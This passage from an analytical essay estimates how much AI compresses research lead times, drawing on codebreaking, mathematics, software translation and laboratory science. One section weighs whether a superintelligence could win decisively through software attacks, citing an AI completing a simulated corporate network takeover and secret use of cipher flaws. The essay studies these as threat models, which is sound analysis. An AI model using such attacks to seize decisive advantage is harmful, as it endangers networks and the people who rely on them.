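Katzke and Futerman would rather have states agree not to build superintelligence, and they argue that monitoring such an agreement would not have to be perfect. In their example, each of two states gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If $p$ is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is better when

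$$10p > 2p + (1-p),$$

which means that $p$ has to be more than one in nine, or about 11%.

This result depends on how bad it is to hold back while the other side races. In their example, a state that does so scores only one point less than it would in a race, although they assume elsewhere that the winner would have its rival at its mercy. If the payoff for being cheated were −100 instead of 0, a state would have to be about 93% sure that the other side would hold back before doing so itself. The lead time affects which figure is more realistic. If a weapon took two years to finish after cheating began, a state that discovered the cheating after six months could still sabotage the project or start its own. If it took two months, the state could do neither, so it would need to be nearly certain of the other side before agreeing to hold back.

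## Lead times where the work is all computation

Nearly all the work in mathematics, codebreaking and most software is thinking and running computers. Because nobody has to build a plant or wait for cells to grow, these fields are the best place to see how AI affects thinking time alone. Even so, lead times in these fields could be very long before AI.

### Two codes that took people years to break

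MD5, a method published in 1992, turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. It is secure only if nobody can make a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a weakness in the core of the method, and in 2004 a Chinese team led by Xiaoyun Wang produced full collisions. On 30 December 2008 Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues announced in *MD5 considered harmful today* that they had used a collision to forge a certificate, the digital document that tells a browser it can trust a website.

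The forged certificate came twelve years after the first known weakness in MD5, but the final computation took only a day or two on about 200 game consoles. The delay was due partly to difficult mathematics and partly to neglect. Sotirov and colleagues noted that companies were still issuing certificates using MD5 four years after the first collisions, and a year after researchers had published the certificate attack in theory.

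DES, the American government's encryption standard from 1977, used a 56-bit key, so an attacker could try all $2^{56}$ keys, about 72 quadrillion. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie first estimated that a machine to do this in a week would cost $650 million. According to a copy of his account at Packet Storm, by the time he and Martin Hellman published the estimate in 1977, they had lowered it to $20 million for a machine that would take a day.

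The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built such a machine with two companies for under $250,000. On 15 July 1998 it found a key after 56 hours, according to *DES Key Search Project*. At 92 billion keys a second, trying every key would have taken about nine days, so it had tried roughly a quarter of them.

Diffie and Hellman already had the method in 1977. The main change over the next 21 years was that chips became much cheaper, so thinking faster would not have saved much of that time unless it led to a different method. Mitsuru Matsui found one in 1993, but it needed about nine trillion blocks of text that the attacker already knew. So even codebreaking can require hardware and data as well as thinking.

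### From chess to open problems

The best-known early case of AI shortening this kind of lead time is DeepMind's AlphaZero. In December 2017, DeepMind reported that the program had overtaken Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of playing against itself. The full training run lasted nine hours and included 44 million games. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play that many.

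Chess is unusually well suited to this approach because its rules simulate the game perfectly and the winner is easy to determine. The four-hour figure also excludes the years DeepMind spent inventing the learning method, much as Moderna's two-day figure excludes decades of work on messenger RNA.

Research mathematics is harder to simulate, but AI has improved at it quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch corrected it in between after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The scores also don't measure how long a discovery takes, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

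Open problems are a better test. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten results in August 2026, after a single result in May. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

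If the failures took as long as the successes, the model spent about 32 hours thinking for each family of results. That is still very little for problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. But the releases, like most lists of historical inventions, contain only the successes. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model couldn't solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

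These hours can't be turned into a compression factor because there is no known human time to compare them with. The collection includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well a computer can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. The conjecture had been open for 24 years, since Subhash Khot proposed it in 2002, but few people had worked on it, and nobody knows how much longer they would have needed. The model could also build on their published work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

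It can also be hard to tell whose ideas a result relies on. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians who had been working on it alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. If the model did start from someone else's unpublished work, the time it took would be only the last part of the lead time.

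### Finding an answer and checking it

OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Formalising a proof means translating it into a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, OpenAI says its models later disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow certain computations must be, on 16 October and formalised the proof the next day.

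Most of the 722 manuscripts lacked that protection. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction in two others that depended on it. It revised 14 more. Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

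Lean proves only the statement someone types into it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the accompanying paper, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

Humans take much longer to understand the proofs. The day after the October release, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the Unique Games proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently almost no human had understood any of the proofs. OpenAI has also withheld a 1,147-page proof about the foundations of particle physics while five physicists decide whether they believe it.

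Much of this delay would not matter for a superintelligence, because it could use a proof before mathematicians understood it. The proof would still have to be right. The sign error shows how one mistake can spread when an AI builds each result on the last, so skipping the check could lose more time than it saved.

A correct proof may also be far from practical use. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow 2026) lists a claimed method for multiplying large $n \times n$ grids of numbers in about $n^{2.25}$ steps, where the usual method takes $n^3$ and the previous record was about $n^{2.37}$. AI systems spend most of their computing time on such multiplications, so a practical version would be extremely valuable. But the methods behind earlier records were faster only for grids far larger than any computer could hold.

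### AI codebreaking

Cryptography gives a more direct comparison with MD5 and DES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. Experts had reviewed HAWK over two years without finding this attack. The model took about 60 hours, including checks, with occasional human guidance, and the work cost roughly $100,000.

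Dividing two years by 60 hours to get a compression factor of almost 300 would be misleading, because nobody has said how many hours the reviewers spent looking for such an attack, and they had other candidates to study. The result is impressive even without the ratio, because it cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK yet.

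The same model also improved the best attack of its kind on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. It found the method in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If the model had found it instantly, the work would have taken about four weeks instead of five, a compression factor of 1.25. The researchers weren't cryptographers, so experts might have checked it faster. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it.

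Claude also needed people to tell it that the problem was worth attempting. At first it concluded that nobody could improve on the existing attacks on AES, and later it tried to switch to another cipher. A researcher had to tell it to keep looking for something new, and without those few sentences the project might have failed.

### Moving half a million lines of code

Only one of these cases includes an estimate of how long people would have taken to do the whole job. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging software written in JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says the translation took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of computing. He guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

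Doing an estimated year of work in 11 days gives a compression factor of about 33. The year is Sumner's guess about a project he says he would never have started by hand, and he works for Anthropic, which makes the AI. The guess may still be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI* describes how a rewrite that engineers expect to take nine months can take more than two years, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version. An 11-day project mostly avoids that problem, so a faster worker can save more time than working speed alone would suggest.

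The factor also depends on the end point. Anthropic began shipping the new version in its coding tool, Claude Code, on 17 June, 45 days after the project began, which would make the factor about eight. Willison (2026) independently confirmed the Claude Code release, but found on 19 July that Bun itself had released the new version only in its test channel. If the end point is an ordinary release, the factor is therefore below five. Sumner's year may not have included the release process, so these lower figures could understate the speedup.

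Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the code at once. They wrote a complete first draft in less than two days, at up to 1,300 lines a minute, but none of it worked. They spent about eight more days getting it to compile and then to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks.

| Project | First version | Checking and fixing | Share spent checking and fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
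| Navier–Stokes solution | 88 hours | 17 hours, by computer | 16% |
| Attack on weakened AES | About 1 week | Nearly 4 weeks, mostly by people | About 80% |
| Bun translation | Under 2 days | About 8 days, mostly by AI | About 80% |

The Bun project was possible because people had spent years writing tests that specified what the new program had to do. Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults that the tests did not detect. An AI designing a new kind of program would have no such tests to start from and would have to work out for itself what counts as correct.

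### Delays inside computers

Some computations can't be sped up by adding machines. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest set a puzzle whose solution required

$$2^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

with $t$ equal to about 80 trillion. The only known way to calculate it was to square a number 80 trillion times, and each squaring needed the result of the one before. A million computers would have been no faster than one. Rivest expected this to take 35 years, but a programmer, Bernard Fabrot, finished in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary computer. A team with specialised hardware needed only about two months.

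Even this wait depended on what people knew, because anyone who could find the two primes that Rivest had multiplied to make $n$ could have skipped almost all the squaring. Nobody knows a practical way to factor a number that large, but nobody has proved that there isn't one. Many fixed waits in computing last only until somebody finds a better method, unlike those in chemistry and biology, which come from nature.

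AI research also involves waiting, because training a large model can take weeks or months and researchers often need the result before choosing the next step. The research depends on judgement too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' versions.

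This is a small test, and a superintelligence would by definition have better judgement than those agents. But it does show that agents can finish the engineering quickly without finishing the research. The lead time to a completed draft would have suggested a dramatic speedup, even though the experts didn't accept the papers.

The same gap appears in ordinary software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Suppose, as a rough guide, that coding became 2.8 times as fast, everything else stayed the same, and finished software appeared 1.3 times as fast. By Amdahl's law,

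$$1.3 = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/2.8},$$

which makes coding about 36% of the work. Instant coding would then speed up releases by a factor of less than 1.6. A superintelligence could take over the other 64% as well, since much of it is presumably deciding what to build, reviewing code and fixing faults. So this limit applies to tools that help with only one part of the job.

People who expect a very fast takeoff usually rely on AI speeding up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that these feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement $r$ times as large. If $r$ is below 1, the total is

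$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

times the original improvement. At $r = 0.5$ the feedback doubles it, and at $r = 0.9$ it multiplies it by ten. Above 1, the improvements keep growing until something else stops them. A loop that can't yet sustain itself may therefore already speed up research a good deal, and a modest rise in $r$ could matter much more later than it does now. Growth also depends on how well many copies can share the work.

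### Could software alone be decisive?

An attack on computers can spread without a factory, as the Slammer worm did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to take it over. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. This result is a success rate, not a completion time, so it can't be used to calculate a compression factor. The network also had no defenders watching for intruders.

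A flaw in a widely used cipher could matter far more than access to one network, because banks, governments and armed forces worldwide rely on the same few methods. The leader could use the flaw secretly for as long as nobody else found it. Even a public flaw can remain useful for years. In his foreword to a book about the DES machine, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using DES for decades because they had spent so much on equipment. In 2012, eight years after the first MD5 collisions, investigators discovered that Flame, a spying program found mostly in the Middle East, had used such a collision to pass itself off as Microsoft software.

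However, Anthropic's results fall far short of this. Its AES attack works on seven of the cipher's ten rounds and would require the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages chosen by the attacker, which is impossible in practice. There may be no practical attack on full AES for a superintelligence to find. Computer networks also differ, so a method that works on one may fail on another, and the most important military systems are often cut off from the internet.

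Victims also repair the damage. After hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. In 2017 the NotPetya attack disabled the shipping company Maersk, which rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days. People may also fix an old weakness quickly once they see that an attack is real. After Sotirov's team revealed its forged certificate, the company it had fooled almost immediately stopped using MD5 for new certificates.

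A simple model shows how much repair matters. If an attacker disables a fraction $a$ of the working machines each day, and each takes $R$ days to repair, the share out of action settles at

$$\frac{aR}{1+aR}.$$

An attacker who disables 10% of the working machines each day can keep half of all machines disabled if repairs take ten days, but only about 9% if repairs take one day. The attacker must keep finding new weaknesses as defenders fix the old ones. A superintelligence might do that much faster than people could, and Anthropic says AI is already finding software flaws faster than people can process them. But defenders with a slightly weaker AI could also use it to find and fix flaws.

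Temporary damage is more likely to be decisive against a rival's AI project than against a whole country. If AI abilities doubled every month, a rival that lost two months to an attack would fall behind by a further factor of four. But the rival could keep backups and disconnect its data centres from the internet. If it had nuclear weapons, it could also threaten physical retaliation, against which the attacker's faster thinking would give much less protection.

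## Measured speedups from AI in laboratory science

AI can shorten one stage of a laboratory project by months and barely change when the project ends. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop and AI cuts the design stage from 12 months to one. The programme then takes 109 months instead of 120, a saving of about 9%. This is a compression factor of 1.1, as Amdahl's law predicts.

The table extends this example. It assumes four years of work before human trials, including the year of design, then five years of trials and one year of regulatory review.

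| What goes faster | New length | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|
| Design, twelvefold | 109 months | 1.1 |
| Everything before the trials, tenfold | 77 months | 1.6 |
| Everything before the trials, tenfold, and the trials, twofold | 47 months | 2.6 |
| Every stage, tenfold | 12 months | 10 |

The whole programme would have to go about 130 times as fast to finish in four weeks. Most published results on AI in the laboratory cover a single stage, and many compare the time taken with AI to a guess about how long people would have taken.

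### A randomised trial with beginners

The largest public randomised trial had a control group, so it avoids the problem of guessing. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that modelled the work of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025.

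Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on that measure. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might instead have made success less likely.

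Success rates measure speed only indirectly. If people kept trying until they succeeded, and each attempt took as long as before, succeeding 1.4 times as often would cut the average time to success by a little under 30%. The direct evidence on time is mixed. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, but they weren't significantly faster at any other task or at the core sequence. They did tend to get further through the tasks. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more people completed the stage with AI than without it.

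Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants with AI thought less of the AI's help as the weeks passed. The models also made frequent mistakes on a task that required more analysis. Newer models might make fewer, but no 2026 model has had a comparable trial. The participants were beginners working alone, whereas a superintelligence could direct experienced staff or robots. The trial is therefore much better evidence of how much chatbots helped novices in 2025 than of how fast a superintelligence could run a laboratory.

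### Robots that work at night

Robots can save time by running experiments when people are not at work. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, working about 21 hours a day, and found a catalyst six times as active as the one it started with. If Yudkowsky is right that closed laboratories waste time, a laboratory that people use for 40 hours a week could still run for at most 168, or 4.2 times as long.

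To do better, the robots would have to run each experiment faster or learn more from it. Chemical engineers at North Carolina State University did this in 2025 with a machine that makes tiny crystals in a flowing liquid. Earlier machines waited for each reaction to settle before measuring it. The new one kept changing the ingredients and measured every half second, which gave at least ten times as much data in the same time. This better way of experimenting is the kind of saving Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find. However, people designed it, and it works for liquids flowing through a tube but not for experiments on mice.

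The most detailed record of an AI choosing its own experiments comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), repeated rounds of experiments are the bottleneck in much of life science, and automated laboratories can remove it. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots and asked it for a cheaper way to make proteins in a broth of cell contents instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, the robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

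The laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures in six months. The best one made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe's $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. This improved a physical product, but it doesn't give a compression factor, because no human team tried the same job at the same time.

It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5. After the third of six rounds, the staff changed the DNA, improved the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the recipe it was trying to beat. Costs then fell sharply. GPT-5 had suggested some of the cheaper ingredients in that paper before seeing it, so it wasn't just copying. The new mixture may not work as well for other purposes. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected only six.

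The timing is more useful than the cost. The mixtures usually had to sit for 20 hours, and that wait can't be shortened unless someone finds a faster reaction. Six rounds of 20 hours add up to five days, or about 3% of the six months. If nothing else had taken any time, the project would have finished about 36 times as fast.

This is evidence for the fast view because it shows how much of the time in an automated laboratory can go to things other than waiting for reactions. People still had to write the robots' instructions, prepare the chemicals, load the machines and buy the ingredients GPT-5 specified. The robots also needed time to fill and measure hundreds of plates. More robots and better planning could have shortened most of these steps. Even the last three rounds took two months, an average of 20 days each, although the reaction itself took less than a day.

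But the work suited automation unusually well. Each test was small, cheap and quick, and a machine could score it by measuring how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 could get thousands of results in each round. A project that tests one large object at a time, such as a missile engine, would yield much less information per round.

### Proteins that stick to their targets

AI has made it easier to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is often an early step towards a drug. Adaptyv Bio, a Swiss company that tests proteins, had Anthropic's Claude models design 1,320 of them. Claude started from an expert-written protocol and used existing design software. According to IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Raises New Safety Questions*, 354 of the designs (26.8%) bound their targets, and Claude found at least one binder for 14 of 15 targets. For one target, 80% of its designs bound,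 compared with 38.3% in an earlier Adaptyv competition. Its strongest designs beat the winners of five of six past competitions.

Citrini Research, an investment firm with no scientists on its staff, worked with Anthropic to find proteins that bind scorpion toxins. Claude spent 64 hours on the designs, according to Infobae's *Una firma de inversión aseguró que la IA de Anthropic diseñó* (2026). Two outside laboratories tested 211 of the designs, and 17 (about 8%) bound a toxin.

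A higher success rate saves tests, but it may not save time. If each design has an independent chance $h$ of working, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-h)}.$$

At a success rate of 8%, a laboratory needs to test about 36 designs to have a 95% chance of at least one success, and at 26.8% it needs about ten. But it can test either number in one batch, so the result would arrive at about the same time. A better success rate saves weeks or months only when an earlier method would have failed altogether and forced another round.

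The later stages are also much longer. Nobody had tested whether any of the 17 proteins stopped the venom from working, even in cells. Andreas Hougaard Laustsen-Kiel, who studies antivenoms at the Technical University of Denmark, said that finding something that binds a toxin is relatively easy and turning it into a medicine is hard. If he is right, the 64-hour result was a speedup in one of the easier stages.

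### A drug designed with AI

Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug that has reached human trials for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company went from starting the search for a target to naming a candidate drug in about 18 months. It says this stage usually takes two and a half to four years, which gives a compression factor of 1.7 to 2.7.

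Insilico announced the results of its first trial in patients in November 2024, about 63 months after the programme began. If the early stage had taken the usual time and the later stages had stayed the same, reaching that point would have taken 75 to 93 months. By this measure, AI made the programme 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast up to then. Including the larger trials that a drug normally needs before approval would reduce the factor further, unless AI also sped those up.

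The trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. Average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The result is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 people, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. Researchers will need years to show that the drug slows the disease over the long term, unless they find a reliable proxy for that effect.

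AI could also save time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trials of drugs that AI companies discovered. In phase 1, which mostly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40 to 65%. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded, close to the usual 28 to 40%. Ten drugs are too few to detect a modest improvement, since the true phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 69%.

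Jayatunga and colleagues calculated that if these rates held, and phase 3 went no better than usual, a drug's chance of getting from phase 1 to approval would roughly double, from 5–10% to 9–18%. A company developing 20 independent drugs at once, each with a 10% chance, would already have an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. At 18% each, it could get about the same chance with 11 drugs. It would spend much less money, but the successful drug would still need the same trials.

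AI has so far sped up the stages of drug development before clinical trials more than the trials themselves. This is partly because AI-designed drugs are recent. One designed in 2025 would normally still be years from finishing its trials in 2026, so it will take years to learn whether AI has shortened them.

### An enzyme found in 21 hours or four years

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from a biology team the company had formed that spring. About 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and chose 20 for closer study. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reported that this would have taken an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed an unusual pattern of repeated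 DNA beside a gene for the enzyme, in viruses that infect bacteria.

If the expert would have needed between two weeks and three months, the search was roughly 16 to 100 times as fast. This is probably the largest speedup among these laboratory results, but it covers only the choice of what to study, because human scientists did all the experiments. They found signs that the system might be programmable, like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but nobody yet knows what it does. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that the team hadn't shown that the enzyme was active.

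Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the discovery was new. He had been sharing his team's research with Claude and said Anthropic's finding matched it, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the RNA molecules linked to them more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes, and he suspects these drafts helped the AI, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*.

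Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. The company claims that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeated DNA and a partner protein as parts of a larger system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. It doesn't claim to have found the enzyme itself, which earlier studies had described.

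The ratio of four years to 21 hours, almost 1,700, would not be a valid compression factor even if Anthropic is right about everything. Mestre's group did more in those four years than search a database, and the 21 hours don't include Anthropic's experiments. If Mestre is right that his drafts helped, the AI also started from a point that had taken him years to reach, but the outside evidence can't settle whether they did. A fair comparison would give a human team and an AI the same published data on the same day and time how long each takes to work out what the enzyme does.

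A similar question came up in 2025 with Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research ideas. José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a problem his team had worked on for about a decade. In two days it suggested the explanation his team had reached but not yet published. Penadés said having the idea at the start would have saved years. *New Scientist* later reported that the AI had read a 2023 paper in which his team gave an important part of the answer. The AI had also listed the idea only as one of several possibilities, while his team had experiments showing it was right.

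Choosing a good hypothesis can save years of experiments in the wrong direction, but measuring that saving requires following the research that comes after. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, came closer to doing this in 2025 with an AI system called Robin. Robin proposed ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. It also chose the experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. The team went from the idea to a submitted paper in about two and a half months. That is fast, but the result was in cells, and a treatment would still need trials in patients.

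### New materials, and one study to discard

The largest claimed time savings come from extending old trends. Generous and colleagues calculate that if protein structure prediction had kept improving at its pace from 1994 to 2016, it would not have reached AlphaFold's accuracy until the 2070s. They also point out that AI found nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken 160 years at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year.

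These examples are a good reason not to assume that progress will continue at its old pace. But the 400,000 compounds are computer predictions, and a laboratory still has to make each one and find out whether it is useful. The bottleneck may move from predicting materials to making them.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, was built to remove that second bottleneck. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days, or more than two a day, with AI choosing the recipes. Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the results and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They believed that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions of known compounds, in which atoms that the computer had put in fixed positions were mixed together.

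The A-Lab team agreed that a person could analyse the X-ray measurements better than its software had, but maintained that the laboratory had made most of its targets. The robots mixed and heated the powders quickly, but the dispute is about whether the AI correctly identified the products. If it didn't, the 17 days leave out the slowest part of the work, as does the time taken to produce an unchecked proof.

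One widely cited study should no longer count as evidence on either side. In late 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted a paper about more than 1,000 scientists at an unnamed materials company. It reported that those with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product prototypes. The study seemed to provide the randomised comparison that the debate lacked, following the gain from discovery to product. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. A smaller gain at the product stage is still plausible, but the paper's figures are not evidence for it.

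### What would support compression to weeks

The best evidence would come from a race between an AI-run laboratory and an experienced human team. Both would start on the same day with the same published knowledge and equipment, and each would finish only when an independent laboratory confirmed that its product worked. If the human team needed two years and the AI a month, the AI would have completed the whole project about 24 times faster. Several such results on different kinds of problem would strongly support the fast view, especially if some required new equipment.

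A cheaper test would be to repeat OpenAI and Ginkgo's project with better models and count the rounds. GPT-5 took six rounds of about a month each. If a newer AI reached the same cost in one round without access to GPT-5's results, reasoning would have replaced experiments. If it still needed six rounds but finished each in two days, the project would take 12 days, and the gain would come from faster laboratory work. If newer models needed the same number of rounds and each still took weeks, that would count against the fast view, provided the problem had room for improvement.

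A harder test would be to have an AI predict the results of 50 phase 2 drug trials before they began, including the best dose and the side effects. If it got nearly all of them right, that would be reason to think some trials could be skipped, at least by someone who didn't need a regulator's permission. If phase 2 success rates stayed near the usual 28 to 40% after several generations of better models, that would suggest that the missing knowledge had to come from experiments on patients.

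We would learn much less from bigger gains in design alone. Even if every binder Claude designed worked, the drug programme in the example would still take about nine years unless something shortened the other stages. For weapons, the most relevant results would come from physical engineering, where an AI would have to design a new machine, get it built and make it work. If its first prototypes regularly worked as predicted, a timeline of weeks would become much more plausible for machines that existing factories could make. If each prototype revealed problems the AI hadn't foreseen, the time needed to build the next one would limit progress.
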